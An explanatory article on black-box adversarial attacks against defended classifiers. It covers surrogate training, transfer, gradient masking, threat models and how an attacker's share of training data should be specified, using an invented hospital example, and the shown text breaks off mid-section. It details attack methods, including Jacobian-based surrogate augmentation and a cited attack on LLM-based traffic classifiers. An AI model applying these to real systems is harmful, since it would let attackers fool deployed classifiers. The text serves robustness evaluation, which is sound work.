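# Black-box attacks on defended classifiers when the attacker holds only part of the training data

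## Adversarial examples, black-box attacks and defended classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It may label a photograph "cat" or "ship", or a file "malicious" or "benign". Most modern classifiers learn to do this from a large set of labelled examples, called the training data. An attacker can often make them give a wrong label by changing an input slightly, in a carefully chosen way, even though a person would notice nothing odd. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A defended classifier includes some mechanism against adversarial examples, and a black-box attack is an attempt to fool a classifier without seeing its internal workings. In one common black-box attack, the attacker first trains an imitation of the classifier, and the success of the imitation depends partly on how much of the original training data the attacker holds.

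### The definition

Write x for the original input, l for its correct class and F for the classifier, so that F(x) = l. The attacker looks for an altered input

x′ = x + η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε,

to which F assigns a wrong class. Here η is the perturbation, the list of changes to the numbers that make up the input, and ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change that the rules of the test allow. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) work with this definition in *Beware the Black-Box*, an experimental comparison of nine defences, and most of the literature uses something equivalent.

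The bars around η denote a measure of its size. For images this is usually the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, and ε then limits the change to each pixel value separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to eight. Mahmood and colleagues used a bound of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

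*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for changes this small to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts each number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so shifting each by 0.05 can move the total by about 154m.

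An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. (The "target" is the classifier under attack together with its defence, not the chosen class.) Targeted attacks are harder, especially for an attacker who cannot see the target. With two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong class (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey).

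That is usual in malware detection, where the bound ε on the size of the alteration also suits the problem less well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an altered malicious program must still do its harm, and that the size of the alteration may not matter at all.

### Attacks with full access

A white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and all its trained parameters, so the attacker can compute a gradient that makes η fairly easy to find. During training, a loss function J measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and the attacker changes the pixels accordingly. Three ways of doing this recur in later experiments.

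The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). It changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard the form in which the attacker starts from a random point within the bound and clips the result after each step to keep it within the bound. Without the random start, PGD is nearly identical to the older basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM).

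*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM, or MI-FGSM). The method takes many steps, each following a running total of the gradients so far, g ← μg + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁, where the factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The running total smooths the path and helps the search get past poor local maxima of the loss.

### What a black-box attacker has instead

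A black-box attacker has no access to the target's parameters and so cannot compute its gradient. The attacker may be able to submit inputs and receive hard labels, which give only the winning class, or scores, which give a confidence value for every class and so carry more information. The attacker may also hold some or all of the target's training data. Mahmood and colleagues sort the main families of attack by which of these three resources they need.

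| Attack family | Training data | Hard labels | Scores | Internal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Score-based black-box | no | yes | yes | no |
| Decision-based black-box | no | yes | no | no |
| Pure black-box | yes | no | no | no |
| Adaptive black-box | yes | yes | no | no |

Score-based and decision-based attackers repeatedly query the target with variations of one input, using its outputs to search for a variation that it misclassifies. The pure and adaptive attackers in the last two rows train their own model, called a surrogate. A pure black-box attacker trains the surrogate on the original data and labels, and never queries the target. An adaptive black-box attacker replaces the original labels with labels obtained by querying the target, so that the surrogate also imitates the defence.

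Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive" broadly, for any attack designed around the details of a particular defence. In the narrower sense, an adaptive black-box attack adapts only through the labels it collects.

### Transfer

A surrogate is useful because of transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. The attacker built the surrogate and has full access to it, so they can run white-box attacks such as FGSM, PGD and MIM on it. They then submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target, without needing the target's gradient.

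Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can use a surrogate model to fool classifiers run by other companies. They had no access to the training data of a classifier hosted by MetaMind and could see only the labels it returned. They trained the surrogate on inputs that they had largely generated themselves and labelled by querying the classifier. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with the surrogate. The same strategy achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

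Transfer is commonly explained by the similarity of decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space that separate one class from another, in models trained for the same task. A perturbation that pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary is then likely to push it across the target's. Papernot and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation, as their surrogates' gradients correlated with those of the targets. If the explanation is right, transfer should also weaken as the two models become less alike, and it does.

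Transfer also depends on the attack method, and the method that works best against the surrogate may not work best against the target. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted examples on a surrogate image classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on a related target, Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. The basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 100% of the time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because many greedy steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target lacks. MIM also fooled Inception v3 100% of the time, but its success rate on Inception v4 was 48.8%, which is why it became a standard choice for attacks through a surrogate.

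Better attacks than MIM have appeared since. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many of them under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MIM fooled VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, while a newer method called GRA fooled it 84.6% of the time. Against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the rates fell to 14.5% for MIM and 46.3% for GRA. A defence that withstands MIM may therefore fail against a newer attack that uses the same surrogate.

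The way the attacker trains the surrogate can matter just as much. One of the best-established defences is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, attacked a set of adversarially trained targets. The targets classified 48.09% of the adversarial examples correctly on average when the attack used ordinary surrogates, but only 13.16% when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. The targets were the same in both cases, so the higher figure reflects a poor choice of surrogate as much as the strength of the defence.

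Targeted attacks transfer less readily than untargeted ones. The cyber-security survey cites a large 2017 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that transferable untargeted examples were easy to produce, but that the second model rarely assigned targeted examples the label the attacker had chosen.

### Gradient masking

Black-box tests are needed because nobody tests a defence against every white-box attack. Evaluators run a few, nearly always based on gradients, and a defence can defeat those without making the classifier any harder to fool. A defence that was secure against every white-box attack would also be secure against every black-box attack, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including training a surrogate.

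Gradient masking occurs when a classifier still has adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs, but its gradient no longer leads to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as some ways of cleaning up an image before classification. It may act at random, so that a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may chain together so many steps of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

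An attack through a surrogate avoids gradient masking without having to be tailored to the defense. The surrogate is a network with ordinary gradients, and a perturbation computed on it will often fool the target too, because masking does not remove the target's weak points.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that a white-box FGSM attack with a bound of 8/255 reduced one classifier's accuracy to 14.04%, while the same attack computed on a separately trained surrogate of the same architecture reduced it to 13.22%. The attacker with less information did slightly better because the classifier's loss was practically zero on some images. The loss was so flat there that its gradient gave no meaningful direction, whereas the surrogate's gradient raised the loss easily.

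Athalye and colleagues list this reversal, in which black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, among five warning signs of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of treating the five signs as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking do not show them.

When gradient masking plays no large part, white-box attacks do more damage than black-box attacks, as expected. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against attacks through a surrogate model. Evaluators run both kinds of test because white-box tests that rely on gradients can miss weaknesses that masking hides, and black-box tests give little evidence of what an attacker with full access could do.

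### Threat models

The 46% and the 64% describe the same network, and neither figure means much without a threat model, which is the security term for a description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be any misclassification, a specific one, or, for malware, only a change from "malicious" to "benign". Knowledge covers what the attacker can see of the target, what the target returns when queried, and how much of the training data the attacker holds. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the input, which for images are usually specified by a norm and a value of ε.

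Carlini and colleagues argue on scientific grounds that a defence needs a stated threat model. Without one, the claim that it is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. They also hold that the attacker should always know how the defence works, even in a black-box test. Designers can keep a small secret, such as a random key, but should not count on the method itself staying hidden.

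Results obtained under different threat models cannot be compared directly. If one defence keeps 60% accuracy against a pure black-box attack and another keeps 50% against white-box PGD, those figures don't show which is stronger. The same holds when the two tests used different norms, or when one attack was targeted and the other was not. Published work often overlooks this. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less access. When they gave one older attack access to surrogate models, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared. Threat models also differ when one attacker has the whole training set and another has a hundredth of it, even if the experiments are otherwise identical.

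## Specifying what the attacker has

The attacker's data share is the percentage of the target's training set that the attacker holds. On its own, it is a poor guide to how strong an attack is. A 10% share of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 photographs, about 500 for each of the ten classes. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that predicts which software vulnerabilities will attract a working exploit. They trained it on 60% of a collection of 4,140 vulnerabilities, only 268 of which had a known exploit. A 10% share of that training set would be about 250 vulnerabilities, including about 16 positive cases, which is very few for training a surrogate.

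### What a data share leaves open

The amount of data is therefore better stated as a number as well as a percentage. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, do this in a formal description of the attacker. Their defence leaves a zone between classes in which the classifier returns a null label, an extra output that marks the input as adversarial. The attacker is an algorithm that takes an input x and returns a perturbation η. It may draw up to D labelled examples and query the target F, within a total of T computation steps and requests. The attack success rate is

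α = Pr[ ‖η‖ ≤ ε and F(x + η) ∉ {l, ⊥} | F(x) = l ],

where l is the correct class and ⊥ the null label. The condition after the bar restricts the count to inputs that the target classifies correctly before anyone alters them. In the buffer-zone tests on CIFAR-10, D was 50,000, the whole training set. For the attack of Papernot and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mahmood and colleagues give D as 150.

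D counts examples from the same distribution as the training data, so a new photograph of a ship counts as much as one that the target was trained on. But in the experiments, the attacker had the target's own training images. A specification should state whether the attacker has the target's own training examples or only examples from the same distribution. It should also give the overlap, the proportion of the surrogate's training examples that the target was also trained on. An attacker who holds 5,000 of the target's 50,000 training images and adds 5,000 of their own has a data share of 10% and an overlap of 50%.

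The way the evaluator draws the sample matters too. A random sample roughly keeps the class proportions of the full set, so a small one may contain very few examples of rare classes. A class-balanced sample avoids that, but gives the attacker a larger fraction of the examples in rare classes than in common ones. Real leaks would often be biased in some other way, such as towards one year or one supplier.

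A pure black-box attacker needs true labels for its examples, but an adaptive attacker can have the target label them instead, using one query per example. Cutting the adaptive attacker's data from 50,000 examples to 5,000 therefore cuts its labelling queries by the same amount. In a sweep, a series of otherwise identical attacks at several data shares, the evaluator should report the number of queries at each share. Otherwise, readers may attribute to the data an effect that comes partly from the queries.

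The attacker may not even know the target's list of classes. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out that antivirus products divide malware into families very differently and keep revising the divisions. Companies also test new classes before announcing them. A surrogate trained with the wrong classes learns decision boundaries that the target doesn't have.

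The specification should state the maximum number of queries and whether they return hard labels or scores. It should also state how many adversarial examples the attacker may submit in the actual attack. Richards and colleagues allow a single campaign because they assume a failed attack alerts the defender. Under this limit, the attacker cannot try ten surrogates against the target and keep the best. An evaluator who reports only the best of ten has in effect allowed the attacker to do so.

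The surrogate's architecture can matter a great deal or very little. Suciu and colleagues' targeted attack on a small MNIST network succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had the network itself, 10% with a surrogate that had one fewer hidden layer, and 20% with one that had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. But in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked language models that label network traffic and got similar success rates from surrogates based on decision trees, a neural network and a linear model.

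An evaluator cannot try every architecture, so in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) recommend at least one surrogate that resembles the target and at least one that does not. They score resemblance from 0 to 1 by comparing the networks' internal activations on the same inputs, and suggest treating scores of at least about 0.55 as similar and scores of at most 0.35 as dissimilar. The evaluator can calculate this score because they have access to the target's internals, but a black-box attacker could not use it to choose a surrogate.

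The specification should also include any pretrained model the attacker starts from, since it brings in knowledge from data outside the attacker's data share. It should also state how much computing the attacker does. Richards and colleagues tried several methods that earlier researchers had designed to improve transfer, mostly using 10 to 100 attack steps. With 250 to 1,000 steps, the methods no longer made any difference.

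### Schemes for grading attackers

Several researchers have tried to put such lists in order. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (𝒟, 𝒳, f, w),

where 𝒟 is the training data, 𝒳 the set of features that the classifier uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only a substitute for that item.

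| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (𝒟, 𝒳, f, w) |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (𝒟̂, 𝒳, f, ŵ) |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (𝒟̂, 𝒳, f̂, ŵ) |
| "Zero" knowledge | (𝒟̂, 𝒳̂, f̂, ŵ) |

Biggio and Roli object to the name of the last category. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on animal pictures and takes pixels as input. Even an attacker with no inside information therefore has a rough idea of the training data and can collect similar data.

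The notation shows which items the attacker lacks, but not how far the substitutes fall short. For example, 𝒟̂ describes both an attacker with 150 images and one with 49,999. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) quantifies this for one item, making the amount of surrogate data a numerical parameter of its experiments. It also lists ways to get the data, such as intercepting network traffic or collecting spam and legitimate emails from another source.

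The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues describes the attacker along four adjustable dimensions: features (which parts of the input the attacker can read), algorithm, instances (which training examples the attacker has) and leverage (which parts of the input the attacker can change). Each dimension comes with questions for the evaluator. Those about instances cover whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known examples are enough to train a robust classifier. The model treats query limits separately, as a constraint on the attacker's budget.

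They applied the scheme to the targeted MNIST attack. An attacker with 35,000 of the 50,000 training images fooled their own surrogate 93% of the time but the target only 18% of the time. Suciu and colleagues compare this with the white-box attacker's 80% and conclude that success falls sharply as the attacker loses training examples. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the white-box attacker had the target network as well as its data. Two of their other results better separate the effect of having less data from the effect of lacking the network. Attackers with 40,000 of the original images and 5,000 or 10,000 new ones from the same source succeeded 18% and 19% of the time, respectively. The amount of data therefore made almost no difference between 35,000 and 50,000 images, and most of the fall from 80% probably came from having to train a separate network.

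The other dimensions also had large effects in the same experiments. Success on the target dropped to 3% when the attacker could not see the outer three pixels of each image. It was 4% when the attacker could change only 18% of the image, and back to 80% when the attacker could change 62%. Two attackers with the same data can therefore differ greatly in strength. For network traffic, Li specifies leverage explicitly by letting the attacker alter what their own computer sends, such as the number of packets, but not the remote server's replies. In one of the five datasets, the attacker can therefore change only 27 of 83 features.

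The US standards agency NIST uses a coarser division. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, and black-box attackers as able to query it but having little or no other knowledge of it. Everything in between is gray-box, and NIST refers readers to the FAIL model for finer distinctions. Under these definitions, an attacker who holds any of the target's training data is gray-box, though much of the research literature calls the same attacker black-box because the parameters are secret. Comparing results across the two vocabularies therefore requires checking what each attacker had rather than relying on the label.

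### Should the attacker get all the data?

The argument for giving the attacker all the training data comes from cryptography. Cryptographers publish the design of a cipher and how its keys are generated, and rely only on the secrecy of the key. In the supplement to their buffer-zone paper, Mahmood and colleagues treat a classifier's trained parameters as the key, and its architecture and training method as the public design. They add that the training data is "often public knowledge", so their attacker has the entire training set and unlimited queries. The trained parameters are still secret, because training is partly random and a second run on the same data gives a different network.

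The analogy with cryptography is a good reason to publish the method, but a weaker reason to give the attacker the training data, which is neither a design nor a key. The case for giving the attacker the data rests on the further claim that training data is often public, and that depends on the application. Data also differs from a key in how easily it can be replaced. The owner of a leaked key can quickly generate a new one, but the owner of a leaked dataset can't collect another, so a defence that depends on secret data can't recover from a leak.

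An attacker with all the training data is also, in principle, at least as strong as one with only part of it, because the first can ignore some of the data. A defence that withstands every attack with the full set therefore withstands every attack with a tenth of it. The same reasoning makes a white-box attacker at least as strong as a black-box one. But evaluators run only particular attacks, and a particular attack may do worse with more data. Suciu and colleagues saw a hint of this in a poisoning attack, in which the attacker slips doctored examples into the training set. 76% of the attempts would have succeeded with knowledge of 35,000 training images, and 74% with full knowledge. With 100 attempts, that difference could easily be chance, but an evaluator who tests only the full-data attacker is still assuming that this attacker is the most dangerous one.

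Richards and colleagues think an attacker is more likely to know a model's architecture than its training data, because companies often publish and discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. Typical transfer experiments assume the opposite, giving the attacker the exact training set and class list while hiding the model. The researchers therefore propose an attacker who knows the architecture but has to build their own dataset, guess the classes and attack without queries. One of their examples is a hospital classifier that estimates pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs, or someone who resells them, would have a motive to fool it. They could photograph faces, but they could not query the system beforehand and would not know which of the many medical pain scales it used.

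This is convincing for hospitals and antivirus companies, but much less so for a classifier trained on a public dataset. Li studies the latter case, with an attacker who trains a surrogate on labelled public benchmark data and never queries the target or learns its architecture. Li says this covers attackers with "public or matched-distribution data", but the main surrogate used the same partition of the data as the rest of the experiment. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has the public data itself, and may overstate how well an attacker with only similar data would do.

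Another difficulty for Richards and colleagues is that a dataset's secrecy depends on the organisation that holds it, not on the classifier. One stolen laptop can compromise that secrecy without any change to the defence. However, Suciu and colleagues argue that tests that overestimate the attacker misrepresent the threat to real systems. Based on such tests, a hospital might reject a defence that would have stopped every attacker it was likely to face.

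A sweep over the attacker's share of the training data is useful both to readers who want a worst case and to those who find the full-data attacker unrealistic. The first group can use the result at 100% and check against the lower levels that the attack was strongest there. The second group can look at the levels they consider plausible, and use the 100% result to estimate how much more effective the attack would be after a data breach, which helps them decide how much to spend on protecting the data.

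### Defences tested at a single strength

Most papers that propose a defence test it against one attacker, often taken from an earlier paper, instead of running a sweep. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator to produce images like those in the training set. For each input, the defence searches for the closest image the generator can produce and classifies that image instead, which is meant to remove the perturbation. In the black-box tests, the target was trained on 50,000 images. The attacker started with 150 images and added synthetic ones labelled by the target, a set-up taken from Papernot and colleagues.

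Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a similar attacker with 160 starting images. Their defence uses a generator to produce the closest match it can to the input in each class, then picks the class with the nearest match. It correctly classified 97.50% of unaltered MNIST test images. Under FGSM attacks from two surrogates, accuracy was 96.09% and 95.63%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 84.48% to 77.56% and 72.13%. They call the model "extremely robust against black-box attacks".

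Both papers took the attacker's starting images from the test set, so the attacker held none of the training data. Samangouei and colleagues report that the attack still lowered the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70%. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, 375 times as many as the attacker of Alirezaei and Tasdizen started with, and these tests don't show whether 96% would have held against an attacker with 6,000 of them. Papernot and colleagues originally used the number 150 to show how little an attacker needs, but such a small number makes a test of a defence easier to pass.

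The buffer-zone tests have the opposite limitation. Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the strongest version of their defence held the attack success rate to 7% while lowering clean accuracy by 17 percentage points. This is a much more demanding test, but it does not show how a weaker attacker would fare. If an attacker with 500 images also succeeded 7% of the time, keeping the data secret would add nothing to the defence. If a version that lowered accuracy less were enough to stop that attacker, an owner whose data is safe might prefer it.

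A single test can also rank defences in the wrong order. Biggio and Roli plot accuracy against the strength of the attack, usually the size of the perturbation. In their hypothetical example, one classifier is better without an attack but worse under a strong one, so the curves cross and the ranking depends on the strength tested. The same can happen when accuracy is plotted against the share of the training data the attacker holds. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against fairly weak attackers but were later broken by stronger attacks.

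### Choosing the levels

Mahmood and colleagues compared nine defences against attackers holding 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. For a training set of 50,000 images, that is 500, 12,500, 25,000, 37,500 and 50,000 images. The attacker's data grows by a factor of 25 between the first two levels, but only 1.33 between the last two. Classifiers usually improve fastest when they have few examples, so a surrogate may go from nearly useless to good somewhere between 500 and 12,500 images, where the study has no measurements. If the attack succeeds 10% of the time at 1% and 50% of the time at 25%, the defence might have failed at 2% or held until 20%.

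Logarithmic steps multiply the data by the same factor each time. For k levels between a smallest share s₀ and 100%, the shares are

sᵢ = s₀ · (100/s₀)^(i/(k−1)), for i = 0, 1, …, k−1.

Five levels spaced by equal ratios from 1% to 100% are roughly 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. This spacing needs no more measurements than equal steps and puts two of them in the gap that equal steps leave at the low end. It also leaves a wide interval at the top, from 30% to 100%. That is probably acceptable, and the nearly flat results of Suciu and colleagues between 35,000 and 50,000 images support this, although they come from one small network. If two neighbouring levels give very different results, the evaluator can add another between them.

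The smallest nonzero level should leave enough examples per class to train on. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is about 50 images per class, but in a training set of the same size with 100 classes it would be about five. A 0% level, at which the attacker has only outside data, also makes sense because Richards and colleagues consider that attacker normal.

Small samples differ by chance, so one draw per level isn't enough at the lowest percentages. A sensible design nests the samples, so that the 3% sample contains the 1% sample and so on, and each step only adds data. It then repeats the whole series with several different starting samples to show how much the result depends on which examples the attacker got.

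### An example: a hospital classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 40,000 chest scans, of which 28,000 are normal, 8,000 show pneumonia, 3,200 show fluid around the lungs and 800 show a suspected tumour. Outside clinics can upload scans and receive a label for each. The hospital adds a defence and wants to test it against someone who alters scans to support false insurance claims. The numbers are invented, but a real specification would need the same form.

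| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class, for scans that the target classifies correctly; a null label counts as failure |
| Permitted change | At most 4/255 per pixel, anywhere in the scan |
| Known to the attacker | The defence method and all four class names |
| Secret | Trained parameters and random seeds |
| Queries | None for the pure attack; 4,000 hard labels for the adaptive attack |
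| Surrogates | One similar to the target, one dissimilar |
| Pretrained models | The same public, general-purpose image model at every level |
| Computing effort | One graphics processor for a week per surrogate; 250 attack steps |
| Attempts | One submission per altered scan |
| Repetitions | Five series of nested samples |

The levels follow the logarithmic scale, and each has a plausible source.

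| Data share | Scans | Source | Likely character of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Public archives of other hospitals | Different scanners and patients |
| 1% | 400 | Subset published with a research paper | 100 scans per class, with labels |
| 3% | 1,200 | Teaching collection copied by a student | Mostly unusual cases, with labels |
| 10% | 4,000 | Insider leak from one department | One scanner, labels missing |
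| 30% | 12,000 | Breach at a labelling contractor | Roughly random, with labels |
| 100% | 40,000 | Full breach of the training archive | Everything, with labels |

The 1% level shows why it matters how the sample is drawn. A random sample of 400 scans would contain about eight suspected tumours. The published subset contains 100, which is one in eight of the tumour scans the target was trained on, but it includes only one in 280 of the normal scans. An attacker who wants to make tumours disappear or appear is much better off with the published subset, although both samples have a data share of 1%.

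The hospital should therefore run two series of tests. The first uses random samples of each size, with true labels, so that only the amount of data changes. The second uses samples that imitate the sources in the table. If the leak from one department yields a weaker attack than a random 10% sample, the bias of the sample or the missing labels must account for the difference, and another run with the labels restored would separate the two effects.

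The query limit needs the same care. At 200 uploads a day, 4,000 queries take 20 days. That is just enough to relabel the 10% sample, but only a third of the 30% sample and a tenth of the full archive. An adaptive attacker would need 200 days to relabel the full archive. The hospital can keep the 4,000-query limit at every level to measure how much extra data helps a realistic attacker, then remove it in one additional run with the full archive to test the worst case that Mahmood and colleagues ask for.

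## Training a surrogate from a small share of the data

A network trained on 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 photographs, will usually classify new photographs badly. An adaptive black-box attacker can enlarge the training set by making up images and having the target label them. The attacker has to choose which images to make up, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, and the attacker can query only a tiny fraction of the 256^3072 possible images. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but their surrogates failed to learn from the target's labels, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target was built for. Their published algorithm starts from a few real examples and generates new ones from them. Mahmood and colleagues use it for the adaptive attacks in their comparison of nine defences.

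### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a set of images, X₀, and an untrained surrogate whose architecture suits the task. They then go through N rounds of three steps:

1. Send the images in the current set, Xₜ, to the target and record the label O(x) that it returns for each image x.
2. Train the surrogate on the images with those labels.
3. Make one new image from each x and add it to the set, which doubles the set's size.

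The third step is

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ∪ { x + λ · sgn(J(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ Xₜ }.

J(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian at x, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the surrogate's score for that class changes as that pixel value increases. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target assigned, J(x)[O(x)], keeps only the signs of its entries (sgn), multiplies them by a step size λ, and adds the result to the image. With pixel values on a scale of length 1 and λ = 0.1, every value moves up or down by a tenth of the scale.

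The target needs no gradient of its own and can be a decision tree, for example. (In their buffer-zone paper, Mahmood and colleagues describe J as the derivative with respect to the surrogate's parameters. That must be a slip, since the step changes the image.)

Papernot and colleagues reason that the attacker needs the most labels where the target model's output changes fastest. Suppose the target classifies x as a ship. The attacker changes x in the direction that the surrogate treats as more ship-like, then queries the target with the new point. If the target labels it a truck, the surrogate was wrong about that direction, and the new point lies across one of the target's decision boundaries. The next round of training corrects the surrogate there. The aim is to copy the boundaries with few queries, even if the surrogate never becomes an accurate classifier.

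However, the step raises the surrogate's score for the assigned class, whereas FGSM lowers it. So once the surrogate is roughly right, the new points tend to move away from the boundary and deeper into the class. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds helps. On handwritten digits, this raised the surrogate's agreement with a neural-network target from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds. They suggest this is because steps in one direction eventually push pixel values out of the valid range, where the attacker has to clip them. Another likely reason is that the reversed steps lead towards the boundary. The version in the nine-defence comparison keeps λ at 0.1.

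### The experiments of 2017

For the attack on MetaMind's classifier, Papernot and colleagues trained one surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. Over six augmentations, the first surrogate's accuracy rose from 24.86% to 81.20% and the second's from 18.70% to 67.00%. The attack succeeded 84.24% of the time with the first surrogate and 78.72% with the second, so the attacker lost little by having no MNIST images.

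They also attacked a classifier of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, which they had trained on 35,000 images. The attacker started with 500 or 1,000 images, and the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples. However, the attacker made many queries. By the paper's formula, six augmentations of 1,000 images produce 64,000 labelled points, which is more than the target's entire training set.

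The perturbations were large by later standards. The MetaMind figures are for ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of length 1, six times the bound that Mahmood and colleagues later allowed on CIFAR-10. Success depends heavily on perturbation size. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the attack succeeded 85.22% of the time at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

Some of the targets had defences. Adversarial training with perturbations of 0.15 gave little protection against larger ones. At ε = 0.4, examples computed on the surrogate fooled the target 71.25% of the time, while examples computed on the target itself fooled it 43.29% of the time. Adversarial training with perturbations of 0.3 was far more effective. At ε = 0.3, the attack fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time but the target only 1.31%. The surrogate had learned to label digits like the target without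 acquiring its resistance to perturbations.

### Counting the queries

Mahmood and colleagues set N = 4 for both of their datasets. The set doubles between rounds, so the surrogate trains on X₀ in the first round and on a set eight times as large in the fourth. They train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64, which also fixes the number of times the surrogate's weights change. If all these settings stay the same at every data share, a sweep on CIFAR-10 looks like this:

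| Data share | Real images | Labelled points in the last round | Weight updates in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4,000 | 6,250 |
| 25% | 12,500 | 100,000 | 156,250 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 200,000 | 312,500 |
| 75% | 37,500 | 300,000 | 468,750 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 400,000 | 625,000 |

An attacker who keeps the labels from earlier rounds makes one query per point, so the third column is also the total number of queries. Relabelling the whole set in each round would take 15X₀ queries instead of 8X₀. That might be worthwhile against a randomised defence, which can give the same image different labels on different queries.

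The published descriptions leave some doubt about these totals. The buffer-zone paper, whose set-up the nine-defence comparison follows, gives a total of 2⁵ × 50,000, or 1.6 million, for its own attack. That would take six rounds under the same counting rule, which the paper also applies to another team's attack, where 150 images and five rounds give 2⁴ × 150 = 2,400 points. The paper's text does mention N = 6, a value taken from Papernot and colleagues, but its table of settings has N = 4. The nine-defence comparison's table also has N = 4, so 400,000 is the more likely total. With either value, the attacker with all the data makes 100 times as many queries as the attacker with 1%.

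### Separating queries from data

A sweep of this kind therefore varies the number of queries along with the data, and the number of queries affects the results even when the data is fixed. The attacks of Papernot and colleagues on Amazon and Google show this, because the attacker started with the same 100 images throughout. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each target misclassified, for two kinds of surrogate. One of them, logistic regression, is a simple linear classifier.

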